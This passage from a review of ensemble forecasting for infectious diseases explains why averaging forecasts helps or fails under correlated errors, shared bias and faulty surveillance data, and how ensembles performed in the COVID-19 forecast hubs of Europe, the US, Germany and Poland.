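The decomposition applies only to squared error, as *Generalized Ambiguity Decomposition for Understanding Ensemble Diversity* (2013) notes. Averaging gains less under absolute error, on which the WIS is based. With 160 deaths, the forecasts of 80, 100 and 150 miss by 80, 60 and 10. These misses average 50, and the average forecast also misses by 50 because all three forecasts are too low. With 120 deaths, the misses average 30, but the average forecast misses by only 10 because the forecasts fall on both sides of the outcome. Statisticians call this bracketing, and averaging reduces absolute error only when it occurs.

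A very inaccurate model can therefore be useful if it errs in the opposite direction from all the others. Kim, Ray and Reich (2024), in *Beyond forecast leaderboards*, found an example in four-week-ahead forecasts of COVID-19 deaths in Massachusetts for the week ending 25 December 2021. They averaged nine models from the US hub, then removed each in turn to see how the ensemble's score changed. CovidAnalytics-DELPHI had the worst weighted interval score (WIS) of the nine, 123.4, compared with 20.4 for Karlen-pypm. Yet removing it hurt the ensemble more than removing any other model. Its forecast was far too high, but the other eight were all too low, so including it moved the average closer to the outcome. Such weeks were exceptions, and over 2021 as a whole, the models that scored well alone were usually also the ones that helped the ensemble most.

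### Correlated errors

The decomposition explains a single forecast after the event. To work out how much averaging should help over many forecasts, statisticians treat the errors as random. Suppose that the K models are equally good. Each has errors with a mean of zero and variance σ², and the errors of any two models have correlation ρ. The variance of a sum is the total of all the variances and covariances, which here means K variances of σ² and K(K − 1) covariances of ρσ². Averaging divides the sum by K and its variance by K²:

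$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar{x} - y) = \frac{1}{K^2}\left[K\sigma^2 + K(K-1)\rho\sigma^2\right] = \sigma^2\left[\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{K}\right].$$

The second term in the last bracket shrinks as models join the ensemble, but the first does not. Grimbeck (2026), in *Infectious disease forecasting using multi-model ensembles*, uses a construction that makes the reason clear. Each model's error eᵢ is the sum of a shared part and a part of its own:

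$$e_i = \sqrt{\rho}\,U + \sqrt{1-\rho}\,\eta_i .$$

The ηᵢ are independent of U and of each other, and each has variance σ². In an average, the ηᵢ partly cancel because some are positive and others negative. U is the same for every model, so averaging leaves it unchanged.

The table gives the share of a single model's error variance that remains after averaging.

| Correlation ρ | 2 models | 4 models | 10 models | 28 models | No limit |
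|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 25% | 10% | 4% | 0% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 48% | 37% | 33% | 30% |
| 0.6 | 80% | 70% | 64% | 61% | 60% |
| 0.9 | 95% | 93% | 91% | 90% | 90% |

If the models' errors have a correlation of 0.6, averaging four models leaves 70% of a single model's error variance, and no number of models gets below 60%. The gain is smaller in units of deaths or cases, because the size of a typical error is the square root of the variance. Averaging four models reduces the typical error by 16%, and averaging an unlimited number would reduce it by 23%. Four models with uncorrelated errors would reduce it by 50%.

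A correlation of 0.6 is realistic. Dudley and Eisenberg (2025), in *Not All Accuracy Is Equal*, compared the errors of selected models that forecast weekly COVID-19 cases for the US hub between July 2020 and December 2022. The average correlation between pairs was about 0.60, which they attribute to similar methods and the same surveillance data. Part of the correlation would remain even if every team used different methods and data, because the same unpredictable events in an epidemic contribute to every model's error. If these events account for 60% of each model's error variance and the rest is independent, ρ is 0.6.

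In a single-model ensemble, any error that the model's equations cause belongs to U.

### Shared bias

So far the errors have had a mean of zero. If model i has a bias bᵢ, meaning that its forecasts are too high or too low by bᵢ on average, the expected squared error of the average forecast becomes

$$\bar{b}^{\,2} + \sigma^2\left[\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{K}\right],$$

where b̄ is the average of the models' biases. Biases in opposite directions can cancel. In a simulation by Kim and colleagues, two forecasters were too low by 1 and 0.5, and the average became unbiased when a third was too high by 1.5. But if every model is too low by the same amount, the average is too low by exactly that amount, however many models it includes.

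Suppose every model's forecasts are 20 deaths too low on average and also have random errors with a standard deviation of 20 and a correlation of 0.6 between models. The expected squared error is 800 for one model, 680 for an average of four and 640 for an average of an unlimited number. The bias contributes 400 in each case.

A long-run average can hide a shared bias that changes direction. Grimbeck ran 15 models on 324 simulated epidemics and took the median of each ensemble's errors as its bias. Across all forecasts, an ensemble that used the models' median was too high by only about 3 hospitalisations. But it was about 137 too low when R was between 1.2 and 3, and about 141 too high when R was between 0.5 and 0.8. Most of the models erred in the same directions.

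Grimbeck infers from the small overall figure that variance, not bias, causes most of the ensemble's error. That fairly describes the whole set of forecasts, but a hospital in a growing epidemic would face the shortfall of 137, and adding more models with the same tendency would not reduce it. Over the whole record, a bias that switches direction in all models at once appears as correlation between their errors. Averaging does not remove this error, whether it is counted as bias or as correlation.

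### What averaging quantiles guarantees

Hub forecasts consist of quantiles, and the simplest way to combine them is one level at a time. The ensemble's 0.9 quantile is the average of the models' 0.9 quantiles, and so on for the other levels. Bracher and colleagues show that the WIS is itself an average of separate losses, one for each quantile. If a forecast puts the quantile of level τ at q, the loss is

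$$L_\tau(q, y) = \begin{cases} 2\tau\,(y-q) & \text{if } q < y,\\ 2(1-\tau)\,(q-y) & \text{if } q \ge y. \end{cases}$$

This is the pinball loss. Its graph against q is a V with its point at the outcome, and one side is steeper than the other unless τ is 0.5. A V is convex, meaning a straight line between any two points on it never passes below it. The loss at the average of several values of q therefore never exceeds the average of their losses. Since this holds at every level, a forecast made by averaging the models' quantiles never has a worse WIS than the models' average WIS.

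For example, suppose that two models put their 0.9 quantiles at 100 and 140, which makes the ensemble's quantile 120.

| Outcome | Loss of the first model (100) | Loss of the second model (140) | Average of the two losses | Loss of the ensemble (120) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 2 | 10 | 6 | 6 |
| 130 | 54 | 2 | 28 | 18 |

When the outcome is 90, both quantiles are above it, and the ensemble's loss equals the models' average loss. When the outcome is 130, the quantiles bracket it, and the ensemble's loss is lower than the average. *Quantile Evaluation, Sensitivity to Bracketing, and Sharing Business Payoffs* proposes this behaviour as a requirement for scores of quantile forecasts: a combined quantile should score better than a randomly chosen forecaster's quantile only when the forecasters' quantiles bracket the outcome. The ensemble's loss of 18 at an outcome of 130 is still nine times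 the second model's. The ensemble is guaranteed a loss no higher than its members' average, but it can still do worse than the best member.

The inequality holds for each target separately, so it also holds for the average over any set of places and weeks that all the models forecast. But the method of averaging has to match the score. Some evaluations measure errors on a logarithmic scale, where the inequality can fail for the ordinary average. If the outcome is 100 and two models forecast 100 and 400, their logarithmic errors are 0 and 1.39, an average of 0.69. The ordinary average of the forecasts, 250, has a larger error of 0.92. The inequality holds again if the forecasts are combined with the geometric mean, which is 200 here and has an error of 0.69.

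In *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation*, Neyman and Roughgarden (2021) match proper scores with methods of combining forecasts that assign probabilities to a list of possible outcomes. They prove that the matching method gives the largest guaranteed improvement in the score over choosing a forecaster at random. For the quadratic score, the matching method is an ordinary average of the probabilities. For the logarithmic score, it is a geometric average, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. In their example, three weather models give a 10%, 25% and 70% chance that a hurricane will hit Miami. The ordinary average is 35%, and the geometric method gives about 31%.

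Many hub ensembles use the median of the models' quantiles, because one extreme forecast can't move it far. But the median's error can be larger than the models' average error, while the mean's can't. If three models forecast 0, 0 and 10 and the outcome is 10, the median matches the wrong majority at 0 and misses by 10. The models miss by 6.7 on average, and so does the mean forecast of 3.3.

Correlation limits the median as much as it limits the mean. For normally distributed errors without bias, Grimbeck derives the approximate variance

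$$\sigma^2\left[\rho + \frac{\pi}{2}\cdot\frac{1-\rho}{K}\right].$$

For the median, the part of the variance that shrinks as models are added is about 1.57 times as large as for the mean, but the part that remains however many models are added is the same. With 15 models and a correlation of 0.6 between their errors, the median would have about 64% of a single model's variance and the mean about 63%.

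### Choosing without knowing which model is best

The models' average score is the score to expect from picking one of them at random. An ensemble that beats this average is useful when forecasters cannot identify the best model in advance, as was often the case during the COVID-19 pandemic. Ray, Brooks and colleagues (2022) report in *Comparing trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths* that some models in the US hub switched between being among the best and among the worst performers within a few weeks.

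Suppose two models have a WIS of 10 and 40 and swap scores every month. Someone who always uses the previous month's better model scores 40 every time. Choosing at random gives an average score of 25, with some months at 40. Averaging the two models' quantiles guarantees a score of 25 or lower every month, without anyone having to predict when the models will swap.

Such changes occur partly because different models suit different phases of an epidemic. Béchade, Lundh and Gerlee (2026), in *Evaluation of respiratory disease hospitalisation forecasts using synthetic outbreak data*, tested 14 models on the simulated epidemics that Grimbeck later used, and found that the models' accuracy varied with the current rate of transmission. To choose the right model, a forecaster would have to know both which phase was coming and which model suited it. Recent scores may not be enough to guide that choice.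 Becker, Sherratt and colleagues (2026), in *The influence of ensemble size and composition*, built ensembles from the European hub models that had scored best over the preceding four weeks and found no particular advantage over using all of them.

This affects how to judge an ensemble that barely beats its best member. Dudley and Eisenberg point out that between April 2020 and November 2021, the US hub's ensemble for deaths had an absolute error of 66% of the baseline's, while the best single model's was 67%. They see this as a disappointing result from 28 models, and it is if the aim is to improve on the best available forecast. But the evaluators identified that best model only afterwards. A health department choosing one model in April 2020 could more reasonably have expected the median model's error, which was 87% of the baseline's.

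Convexity also guarantees that averaging quantiles gives the ensemble a WIS no worse than its worst member's, but the ensemble can still score worse than most of its members. If three models forecast 100, a fourth forecasts 400 and the outcome is 100, the average of 175 is less accurate than three of the four forecasts.

For averaging to be a good choice, the models' errors must differ, they must not have a common bias, and each model must be of usable quality. How good a weaker model must be depends on the correlation. Take two unbiased models, and let the standard deviation of the weaker model's errors be r times that of the better model's, which is σ. The variance of their average is

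$$\frac{\sigma^2\,(1 + r^2 + 2\rho r)}{4}.$$

This is smaller than the better model's own variance, σ², only if

$$r < \sqrt{3+\rho^2} - \rho .$$

If two models' errors are uncorrelated, the weaker model's typical error can be up to 73% larger than the better model's before averaging them does harm. The limit falls to 23% at a correlation of 0.6 and 5% at 0.9. Beyond these limits, the better model alone would be more accurate than the average, provided that someone knew which one it was. Kim and colleagues give an example from ten models that forecast US deaths between November 2020 and November 2022. An equally weighted average of the models had a slightly better WIS when it left out one of them, the hub's baseline.

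An ensemble may avoid large failures even if it is usually no better than a good single model. In the 324 simulated epidemics, Grimbeck compared the median ensemble with the best single model, which forecasts new hospitalisations from past ones and an estimate of R. The two had the same average rank for accuracy, and the ensemble was seldom the most accurate forecast. Their errors were similar up to the 73rd percentile, but in the worst 27% of cases the single model's errors were much larger than the ensemble's. When Grimbeck repeated the comparison on 96 simulated scenarios for Norway, the models' errors were more strongly correlated and the ensemble had no clear advantage in the worst cases.

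## What does combining do about noisy and revised data?

Most epidemic models start from the same official counts, so a fault in those counts can push many forecasts in the same direction. Combining forecasts helps with some of these faults but not others.

### How noise gets into the counts

Weekday effects are the most regular kind of noise. Villanueva, Conesa and colleagues (2024), in *Country-report pattern corrections of new cases*, compared each day's reported cases in European countries with the average of the seven days centred on it. In autumn 2020, the European total was roughly 20% below that average on both Mondays and Tuesdays, when the effects of the weekend reached the database. In Switzerland the low days were Sunday and Monday, and in Finland the pattern changed considerably from week to week. The European and US hubs asked for weekly totals, which removes most of this variation.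 A model fitted to daily counts has to correct for weekday effects, or it may project a Monday dip forward as a fall in infections.

Reporting delays make the latest counts too low. Germany's seven-day hospitalisation incidence was an extreme case because it counted people hospitalised with COVID-19 by the date the authorities registered their infection, rather than the date of admission. Someone registered on 1 March and admitted on 11 March therefore raised the figure for 1 March retroactively. The series dipped at its recent end regardless of the epidemic's actual course, and *Collaborative nowcasting of COVID-19 hospitalization incidences in Germany* (Wolffram, Abbott and colleagues, 2023) notes that a value could take weeks or months to settle.

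Authorities sometimes release a backlog of old cases in a single day. On 24 November 2020, Poland added 22,000 cases from previous weeks to its record. *A pre-registered short-term forecasting study of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* (Bracher, Wolffram and colleagues, 2021) was collecting forecasts from 13 teams at the time. Only two teams, both based in Poland, explicitly accounted for the added cases.

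Changes in testing are harder to correct than reporting delays, because later revisions can add cases that were reported late but not infections that nobody tested for. In early September 2020, Poland began requiring four symptoms for a test, and in late October it reduced the requirement to one. Reported cases could then rise even if infections did not.

### One false low count

Suppose a district has 1,000 cases every week, but the latest week shows only 800 because a fifth of the results are late. The table gives forecasts for four weeks ahead from four simple rules. With the correct count, all four rules would forecast 1,000.

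| Rule | What it carries forward | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line through the last two counts | a fall of 200 a week | 0 |
| Growth rate between the last two counts | a fall of 20% a week | 328 |
| Persistence | the latest count | 800 |
| Exponential smoothing without a trend, α = 0.3 | a level of 0.3 × 800 + 0.7 × 1,000 | 940 |

The false count distorts the two trend rules most because they project the apparent fall as well as the low level. The smoothed rule's forecast hardly changes. But smoothing makes the forecast too high when the fall is real. If infections had kept dropping by 20% a week, 328 would have been right, and the smoothed forecast of 940 would have been almost three times the correct number.

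The average of the four forecasts is 517. If cases stay at 1,000, its error is 483, which equals the average error of the individual forecasts because all of them are too low. The average would then be much more accurate than the straight-line forecast but less accurate than smoothing.

### Shared and separate faults

More generally, suppose that an error of δ in the latest count moves model i's forecast by sᵢδ. The sensitivity sᵢ is 5 for the straight line above, 1 for persistence and 0.3 for smoothing. If K models all use the faulty series, their average forecast moves by

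$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} s_i\,\delta = \bar{s}\,\delta .$$

Combining replaces one model's sensitivity with the average sensitivity. Adding more models of the same kinds doesn't reduce it further.

If each model instead uses its own source, with its own error δᵢ, the average moves by

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} s_i\,\delta_i ,$$

and errors in opposite directions partly cancel. When the sources' errors are independent and all the sensitivities are equal, four sources halve the typical effect. This is the earlier formula for correlated errors, with a correlation of 0 for separate sources and 1 for a single faulty one.

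Teams that use the same data source can also make different errors if they process it differently. Suppose two teams see the raw count of 800. One assumes that 85% of cases have been reported so far and corrects the count to 941. The other assumes 75% and gets 1,067. The average is 1,004, close to the truth. But if delays have recently lengthened and both teams still assume 90%, both get 889, and the average is also 889.

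Real forecasts fall between these extremes, because teams mostly add other sources to the case counts rather than replacing them. Of the 28 models of US deaths that Cramer and colleagues evaluated, 24 used case counts, ten used hospitalisation data and nine used data on people's movements. Extra sources did not guarantee accuracy, and three of the seven best individual models used only counts of cases, hospitalisations and deaths.

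Ray and colleagues favour taking the median of the forecasts for other reasons, but it also protects against a single model that mishandles a bad count. It offers less protection when most models mishandle the count, because the median follows the majority. This was a risk after the Polish backlog, for which most teams had made no explicit adjustment.

### How the Australian teams handled their data

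From July 2020, a consortium of researchers gave the Australian government weekly ensemble forecasts of daily cases in each of the eight states and territories. *Ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 activity to support Australia’s pandemic response* (Moss, Tobin and colleagues, 2026) describes the inputs to these forecasts up to December 2022. All four teams used case lists from the national surveillance system, and each also used other inputs.

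| Team | Type of model | Additional data |
|---|---|---|
| Defence Science and Technology Group | SEIR with random variation | mobility, behavioural surveys, vaccination records |
| University of Melbourne | SEIR with random variation | behavioural surveys, vaccination records |
| University of Adelaide | branching process, in which each case infects a random number of others | mobility, vaccination records |
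| Monash University | autoregressive | case counts from other countries |

The case lists became less complete as the epidemic grew. They gave the date on which symptoms began for 82% of cases in 2020, 48% in 2021 and 38% in 2022. The consortium used the typical delay between symptoms and notification to estimate the missing dates and to correct recent counts for late reports.

These corrections could be wrong. In late July 2020, as a wave in Victoria neared its peak, the consortium found that delays had lengthened and that its corrected counts for the latest days were still too low. The ensemble's forecasts before the peak also tended to be too low. Moss and colleagues do not measure how much of the shortfall came from the data, but a correction that is too small lowers every forecast that relies on it.

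The two SEIR teams attributed different shares of the weekday variation in counts to testing and to transmission. A low Sunday count may mean that fewer people sought a test, in which case a model should largely ignore it, or that people met fewer others, in which case the model should reflect it in the transmission rate. The teams could therefore infer different recent trends from the same counts. Such differences let errors cancel when forecasts are combined, though nobody tested whether they did so here.

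The consortium also screened forecasts before combining them. If a state's data had a known or strongly suspected fault that processing could not fix, the weekly report contained no ensemble forecast for that state. At weekly meetings, members could exclude a model whose forecast responded too strongly to the latest counts. Members were in direct contact with the officials who kept the data, so they heard about problems quickly. Most exclusions removed only one version of a team's model, usually because its recent forecasts had large, systematic errors.

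The ensemble ranked first or second in about two-thirds of daily comparisons, but that result reflects both the screening and the averaging. Moss and colleagues do not report how an unscreened ensemble would have performed.

Screening can also help a single model. Villanueva and colleagues fitted a Gompertz curve, a simple S-shaped growth curve, to each European country's last 14 days of cases, then refitted it using slightly shorter and longer periods. One forecast for Slovenia changed by more than 40% when the period grew from 14 days to 15. They rejected any forecast that changed by more than 25% when they added or removed a day, or by more than 35% across periods of 12 to 18 days. This rule removed about a fifth of 480 forecasts, leaving no forecast in those cases. Among one-week forecasts, the share with errors above 50% fell from about 4% to 2%.

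Correcting for the weekday pattern also helped in some countries. Villanueva and colleagues divided each day's count by the usual ratio for that weekday in that country. Forecasts improved greatly for Spain and the Czech Republic, stayed about the same for the Netherlands, and became worse for Finland. However, the researchers calculated the 2020 ratios from the same three months they were forecasting, so the correction used data that a team forecasting at the time would not yet have had.

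### Combining nowcasts

A nowcast estimates what a recent count will be once the late reports have arrived. *Post-processing and weighted combination of infectious disease nowcasts* (Amaral, Wolffram and colleagues, 2025) combined nowcasts of the German hospitalisation series from eight independently run models. Each day, every model estimated quantiles for that day and the previous 28 days. The evaluation covered 81 days from February to April 2022.

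This is a good test of what happens when teams process the same incomplete data differently. The models erred in different ways. SZ was usually too low, RIVM, the most accurate of the eight, tended to be too high, and several others gave intervals that were much too narrow. Both the plain mean and the plain median of the eight had a clearly better WIS than every individual model. The intervals of both combinations also had better coverage than those of most models, but still contained the outcome less often than they should have.

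Amaral and colleagues then tried to correct each model using its past errors. If x is the count reported so far and q is one of the model's quantiles, the corrected quantile is

$$q' = x + \phi\,(q-x).$$

The correction multiplies only the predicted number of hospitalisations still to be reported by a factor φ. If 800 hospitalisations are already on record and a model's median is 900, a φ of 2 raises the median to 1,000. The value of φ was chosen separately for each quantile level to give the best score on earlier nowcasts. The correction removed SZ's clear downward bias and improved almost every model. It could do little for the KIT model, because that model's errors changed with the day of the week.

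Weighting the models can't remove a bias they all share, so Amaral and colleagues also tested an ensemble that combined performance-based weights with a rescaling factor like φ. For Germany as a whole, this ensemble had a slightly worse WIS than the plain average. Weights based on the inverse of each model's past score did about as well as equal weights.

Correcting the eight models first and then averaging them also gave a worse WIS than averaging the originals, which was more surprising. Amaral and colleagues suggest that applying the same kind of correction to every model made the nowcasts more alike, so fewer errors cancelled. They found that the correction had reduced the distances between the models' nowcasts. The evaluation was retrospective and covered only about twelve weeks of one epidemic, so the small differences between methods of combining deserve little weight. The advantage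 of the plain averages over the individual models was much larger.

### Refitting models to noisy copies

Another approach is to build random noise into the ensemble. Chowell and Luo (2021), in *Ensemble bootstrap methodology for forecasting dynamic growth processes using differential equations*, fitted three growth curves (the Gompertz, the Richards and a generalised logistic) to the same counts and combined them, weighting each in inverse proportion to its mean squared error. They then generated many noisy copies of the data, refitted the curves to each copy, and used the spread of the resulting forecasts to form a 95% interval.

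They compared two ways of generating the copies. The first draws each day's count at random around the weighted average of the three fitted curves. It uses a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean. The second chooses one of the curves at random for each day, with probability wᵢ, and draws the count around that curve. If fᵢ is the value of curve i on a given day and f̄ is the weighted average, both methods have the mean f̄, but the second has the variance

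$$\bar{f} + \sum_i w_i f_i^2 - \bar{f}^{\,2}.$$

The first term is the Poisson noise, and the other two measure disagreement between the curves. Two equally weighted curves at 80 and 120 give a mean of 100 under both methods, but the standard deviation is 10 under the first method and about 22 under the second.

The extra width made a large difference to coverage on simulated epidemics.

| Source of the simulated data | Horizon | Coverage, counts drawn around the average curve | Coverage, curve chosen at random each day |
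|---|---|---|---|
| Gompertz curve | 20 days | 53% | 92% |
| SEIR model with a falling R | 10 days | 80% | 91% |
| SEIR model with a falling R | 20 days | 62% | 95% |
| Ebola forecasting challenge, first scenario | 4 weeks | 76% | 89% |

Chowell and Luo also used data from eight real epidemics, including influenza, plague, SARS and COVID-19. In seven of them, choosing curves at random gave the best coverage and, at most horizons, the best interval score. Individual curves often had smaller errors in their central forecasts, so the method's main benefit was more accurate estimates of uncertainty.

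We can learn little from these results about reporting faults. Poisson noise is independent from day to day and small for large counts. At 1,000 cases a day its standard deviation is about 32, whereas a 20% weekday shortfall is 200 cases and recurs every week. If a reporting delay has lowered the latest counts in the original series, it also lowers the fitted curves, and the noisy copies scatter around those curves. The four Ebola scenarios differed in data quality, but also in behaviour and interventions, so they can't be used to isolate the effect of data quality. The random-choice ensemble was best in two of them, while single curves matched or beat it in the other two.

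### Are ensembles "more robust to data quality issues"?

Grieve, Yang and colleagues (2023) write in *The importance of investing in data, models, experiments, team science* that ensembles performed better than any one model and "were more robust to data quality issues". They cite nine studies for this and describe two in support, the US evaluation by Cramer and colleagues and the German and Polish study. Neither of these two measured whether an ensemble responds less to faulty data than its component models do.

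This robustness appears to have limits. In the German and Polish study, Bracher and colleagues observed that forecasts share the limitations of the data they refer to, and gave the Polish backlog as a striking example. They also found that their ensembles did not clearly outperform the individual models.

The US study has more direct evidence about backlogs. When a state added many old deaths to its latest weekly count, the baseline model often made a large error because it projected that count forward. Cramer and colleagues report that the other models generally showed no unusual errors, possibly because teams had adjusted the recent data. This suggests that individual models handled backlogs well on their own, so an ensemble can seem robust compared with the baseline without being more robust than its components.

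Claims about robustness also depend on which version of the data is used to score the forecasts. If a week's first published count is 800 and the final count is 1,000, a forecast of 800 matches the first count but is 20% below the final one. Bracher and colleagues asked teams to forecast cases by the date on which national authorities received the reports. Those counts seldom changed afterwards, but the teams had to predict reporting delays as well as the epidemic. Bracher and colleagues scored the forecasts against two international databases and found similar overall results with both. Moss and colleagues used the counts available at the end of their study, so if a forecast started from incomplete data, any error in correcting them counted against it.

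Even a "final" count can be an unfair standard for judging nowcasts. The original comparison of the German nowcasts used the counts available on 8 August 2022, which left 181 days for revisions to the count for 8 February but only 100 days for the count for 29 April. Most teams had assumed that revisions would end after 40 days, so later additions made their nowcasts seem too low, particularly for the earlier dates. Amaral and colleagues instead scored each nowcast against the count as it stood 40 days after the date it covered.

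Evaluators also have to decide which anomalous weeks to leave out. Cramer and colleagues did not score 11 weekly counts that were negative because states had removed deaths from their totals. When they analyzed individual waves more closely, they excluded places with substantial data revisions. In the main analysis, the ranking of models was stable whether or not they included individual outlying or revised counts. The ensemble's overall lead therefore did not depend on a few anomalous weeks, but this doesn't show how well the ensemble handled those weeks.

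Suppose a state with about 100 deaths a week adds 400 old deaths to one week and reports 500. Forecasts of 90 and 110 for that week miss by 410 and 390, so the higher one scores better only because of the added deaths. Leaving that week out makes the comparison fairer. But the next week's forecasts show how each model responds to bad data. A model that uses the 500 uncorrected may forecast 500 again, while one that discounts it may forecast 100. An evaluator who leaves out both weeks discards this evidence.

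## How did ensembles perform across countries?

Ensembles usually outscored most of their component models, and did so more reliably for deaths than for cases. Most of the evidence comes from three hubs that collected forecasts in real time during the pandemic: one for Europe, one for the United States, and one for Germany and Poland.

### The European hub

From 8 March 2021 to 7 March 2022, teams sent the European COVID-19 Forecast Hub weekly forecasts of cases and deaths in 32 countries, one to four weeks ahead. Sherratt and colleagues collected forecasts from 48 models and evaluated 29 of them. Their ensemble gave every model equal weight, using the mean of the models' quantiles until late July 2021 and the median after that.

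In the evaluation, up to 15 models forecast German cases one week ahead, but only six forecast Finnish deaths two weeks ahead. Every ensemble forecast combined at least three models.

Sherratt and colleagues gave each model one relative WIS for every combination of country, horizon and quantity it forecast. The ensemble beat 83% of the 886 model scores for cases and 91% of the 763 for deaths. Each score summarises many weeks, so these percentages do not measure how often the ensemble did better in a given week. The ensemble's median relative WIS was 0.71, and the middle half of its scores lay between 0.61 and 0.88. The participating models had a median of 1.04, so a typical model did slightly worse than a baseline that predicted no change.

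The table shows in how many of the 32 countries the ensemble beat most or all of its component models.

| | Cases | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Beat 75% of the models, all four horizons | 22 | 30 |
| Beat every model, all four horizons | 3 | 8 |
| Beat 75% of the models, two weeks ahead | 25 | 30 |
| Beat every model, two weeks ahead | 12 | 26 |

The ensemble came first in 26 of the 32 countries, far more than luck would explain. An ensemble no better than its components would come first against six other models about one time in seven, or in four or five of the 32 countries, and less often against more models. For case forecasts two weeks ahead, however, at least one model beat the ensemble in 20 countries.

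The forecast horizon affected performance much more for cases than for deaths. The ensemble's median relative WIS for cases worsened from 0.62 at one week to 0.9 at four weeks, when the ensemble was only slightly better than the baseline. For deaths, the score rose from 0.69 to 0.76. The intervals for cases had about the right coverage one week ahead but were increasingly too narrow at longer horizons, while the 95% intervals for deaths had about the right coverage at all four horizons.

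Sherratt and colleagues left out forecasts from any week whose count later changed by more than 5%, and from the week after it, so these results come from fairly clean data. They did not formally test the differences between models for statistical significance.

### Why deaths were easier to forecast than cases

Most people who die of COVID-19 were first reported as cases, often weeks earlier. Forecasters can therefore use recent case counts to predict deaths, but they have no equally good early signal for cases. *National and subnational short-term forecasting of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* (2022) describes this as the difference between following a leading indicator and extrapolating a trend.

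A simple model shows how much the delay helps. Let C be weekly cases, f the share of cases who die, and πₛ the share of those deaths reported s weeks after the case. Deaths h weeks from now are then

$$D_{t+h} = f\sum_{s\ge 0}\pi_s\,C_{t+h-s}.$$

Terms with s of at least h depend only on cases already recorded. Suppose 1% of cases die, and 10% of the deaths appear in the same week as the case, 20% after one week, 30% after two, 25% after three and 15% after four. Cases have been steady at 10,000 a week, and the forecaster expects that to continue, but they jump to 20,000 next week and stay there.

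| Weeks ahead | Share of deaths from cases already reported, if cases stay steady | Actual deaths | Error of a forecast of 100 deaths | Error of a forecast of 10,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 110 | 9% | 50% |
| 2 | 70% | 130 | 23% | 50% |
| 3 | 40% | 160 | 38% | 50% |
| 4 | 15% | 185 | 46% | 50% |

The errors are percentages of the actual number. The forecaster misses the jump in cases completely, but the death forecast is still fairly accurate for the first two weeks. The delay also spreads the jump over several weeks, so deaths change more smoothly than cases.

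Sherratt and colleagues give this smoothing as one reason for their results. Another is that one COVID-19 case typically leads to the next in less than a week, so a case forecast for more than two weeks ahead spans several rounds of infection and is accurate only if transmission and testing stay stable throughout. Death records also had fewer errors and fewer later corrections than case records. Finally, vaccination changed the trend in deaths gradually, which helped models that extrapolate trends.

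A Slovenian model discussed below shows a similar contrast in percentage errors. *Extended compartmental model for modeling COVID-19 epidemic in Slovenia* (Fošnarič, Kamenšek and colleagues, 2022) evaluates its own model for 2021 and reports that the median error for weekly cases rose from about 3% at one week ahead to 15% at four. For deaths, the median error was 9.8% at every horizon.

Case counts predict deaths less reliably when the share of cases that are fatal is changing. In Germany, total cases levelled off in November 2020, and several models predicted that deaths would soon level off too. But cases kept rising in the oldest age groups, where the risk of death is highest. Most models in the German and Polish hub did not separate cases by age, and Bracher and colleagues suggest this may be why these models predicted too few deaths in late November and December.

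### Deaths in the United States

The US hub has the longest record. Cramer and colleagues evaluated its forecasts of deaths over 79 weeks, from late April 2020 to late October 2021, in 55 places: the 50 states, four other jurisdictions and the whole country. The ensemble had a relative WIS of 0.61, the best of the 28 models they compared. Seven individual models scored 0.75 or lower. Ten models, including the baseline, scored 1 or higher.

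The ensemble's main strength was consistency. Cramer and colleagues ranked the models' forecasts for up to 17,006 combinations of place, week and horizon. The ensemble was the only model to rank in the top half for more than 85% of its forecasts, but it produced the best forecast less often than any other model. Averaging should produce this pattern, because a combined forecast lies among its components, and one of them is usually closer to the outcome.

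The ensemble was the only model to outperform the baseline in every place, but its advantage varied. Its relative WIS was about 0.4 in New York, New Jersey and Indiana, and about 0.9 in Vermont, Guam and the US Virgin Islands. It was also the only model whose 50% and 95% intervals both had close to the right coverage over the whole period.

The ensemble's worst four-week-ahead forecasts were for early December 2020, during the winter surge, when 15 of 26 other models outscored it.

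Using a different scoring method, Colonna, Nane and colleagues (2022) found in *A retrospective assessment of COVID-19 model performance in the USA* that most of 22 individual models did worse than the baseline on four-week-ahead forecasts of deaths in 2021. In Cramer and colleagues' evaluation, about two-thirds of the models had beaten the baseline.

Colonna and colleagues scored each model's calibration with a method designed for judging human experts. Five quantiles of each forecast divide the possible outcomes into six ranges, which should contain 5%, 20%, 25%, 25%, 20% and 5% of the actual outcomes. Over 40 weeks, a well-calibrated model would have about two outcomes in each of the outermost ranges. The calibration score is the probability, calculated with a statistical test, of a mismatch at least as large as the observed one if the model's stated uncertainty were correct.

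Suppose ten outcomes fell in each of an overconfident model's two outermost ranges, six in each of the next two and four in each of the middle two. The model's calibration score would be below one in ten million. The method multiplies this by a score that rewards narrow intervals, but that score typically varies by a factor of three or less, which is too little to offset such poor calibration. The WIS is more lenient because it penalises each miss in proportion to its size.

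Many models had narrow intervals that missed too often, and this method penalizes such misses far more than the WIS does. Colonna and colleagues also studied a shorter period and only one forecast horizon, so the scoring method may not explain the whole difference. The hub's ensemble performed well under both methods.

### Germany and Poland, in two periods

The ensemble's first results in the German and Polish hub were less favourable. Bracher and colleagues publicly registered their evaluation plan on 8 October 2020, before the first forecasts, so they could not choose their criteria after seeing the results. The plan named the median ensemble as the main one and focused on forecasts one and two weeks ahead. The first study covered ten weeks from October to December 2020. *National and subnational short-term forecasting of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* reports the second study, which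 covered twelve weeks of forecasts from January to March 2021, with outcomes running into April.

The table, calculated from the published scores, gives each forecast's average WIS as a fraction of the baseline's, with the best single model named in brackets. It includes only models that regularly gave full sets of quantiles, and leaves out two entries that were averages of several forecasts.

| Target and horizon | Ensemble, autumn 2020 | Best single model, autumn 2020 | Ensemble, early 2021 | Best single model, early 2021 |
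|---|---|---|---|---|
| German cases, 1 week | 0.62 | 0.44 (Epi1Ger) | 0.59 | 0.58 (itwm-dSEIR) |
| German cases, 2 weeks | 0.98 | 0.82 (Epi1Ger) | 0.73 | 0.79 (itwm-dSEIR) |
| German deaths, 1 week | 0.51 | 0.46 (EpiNow2) | 0.54 | 0.68 (EpiNow2) |
| German deaths, 2 weeks | 0.42 | 0.46 (EpiNow2) | 0.43 | 0.45 (ITWW) |
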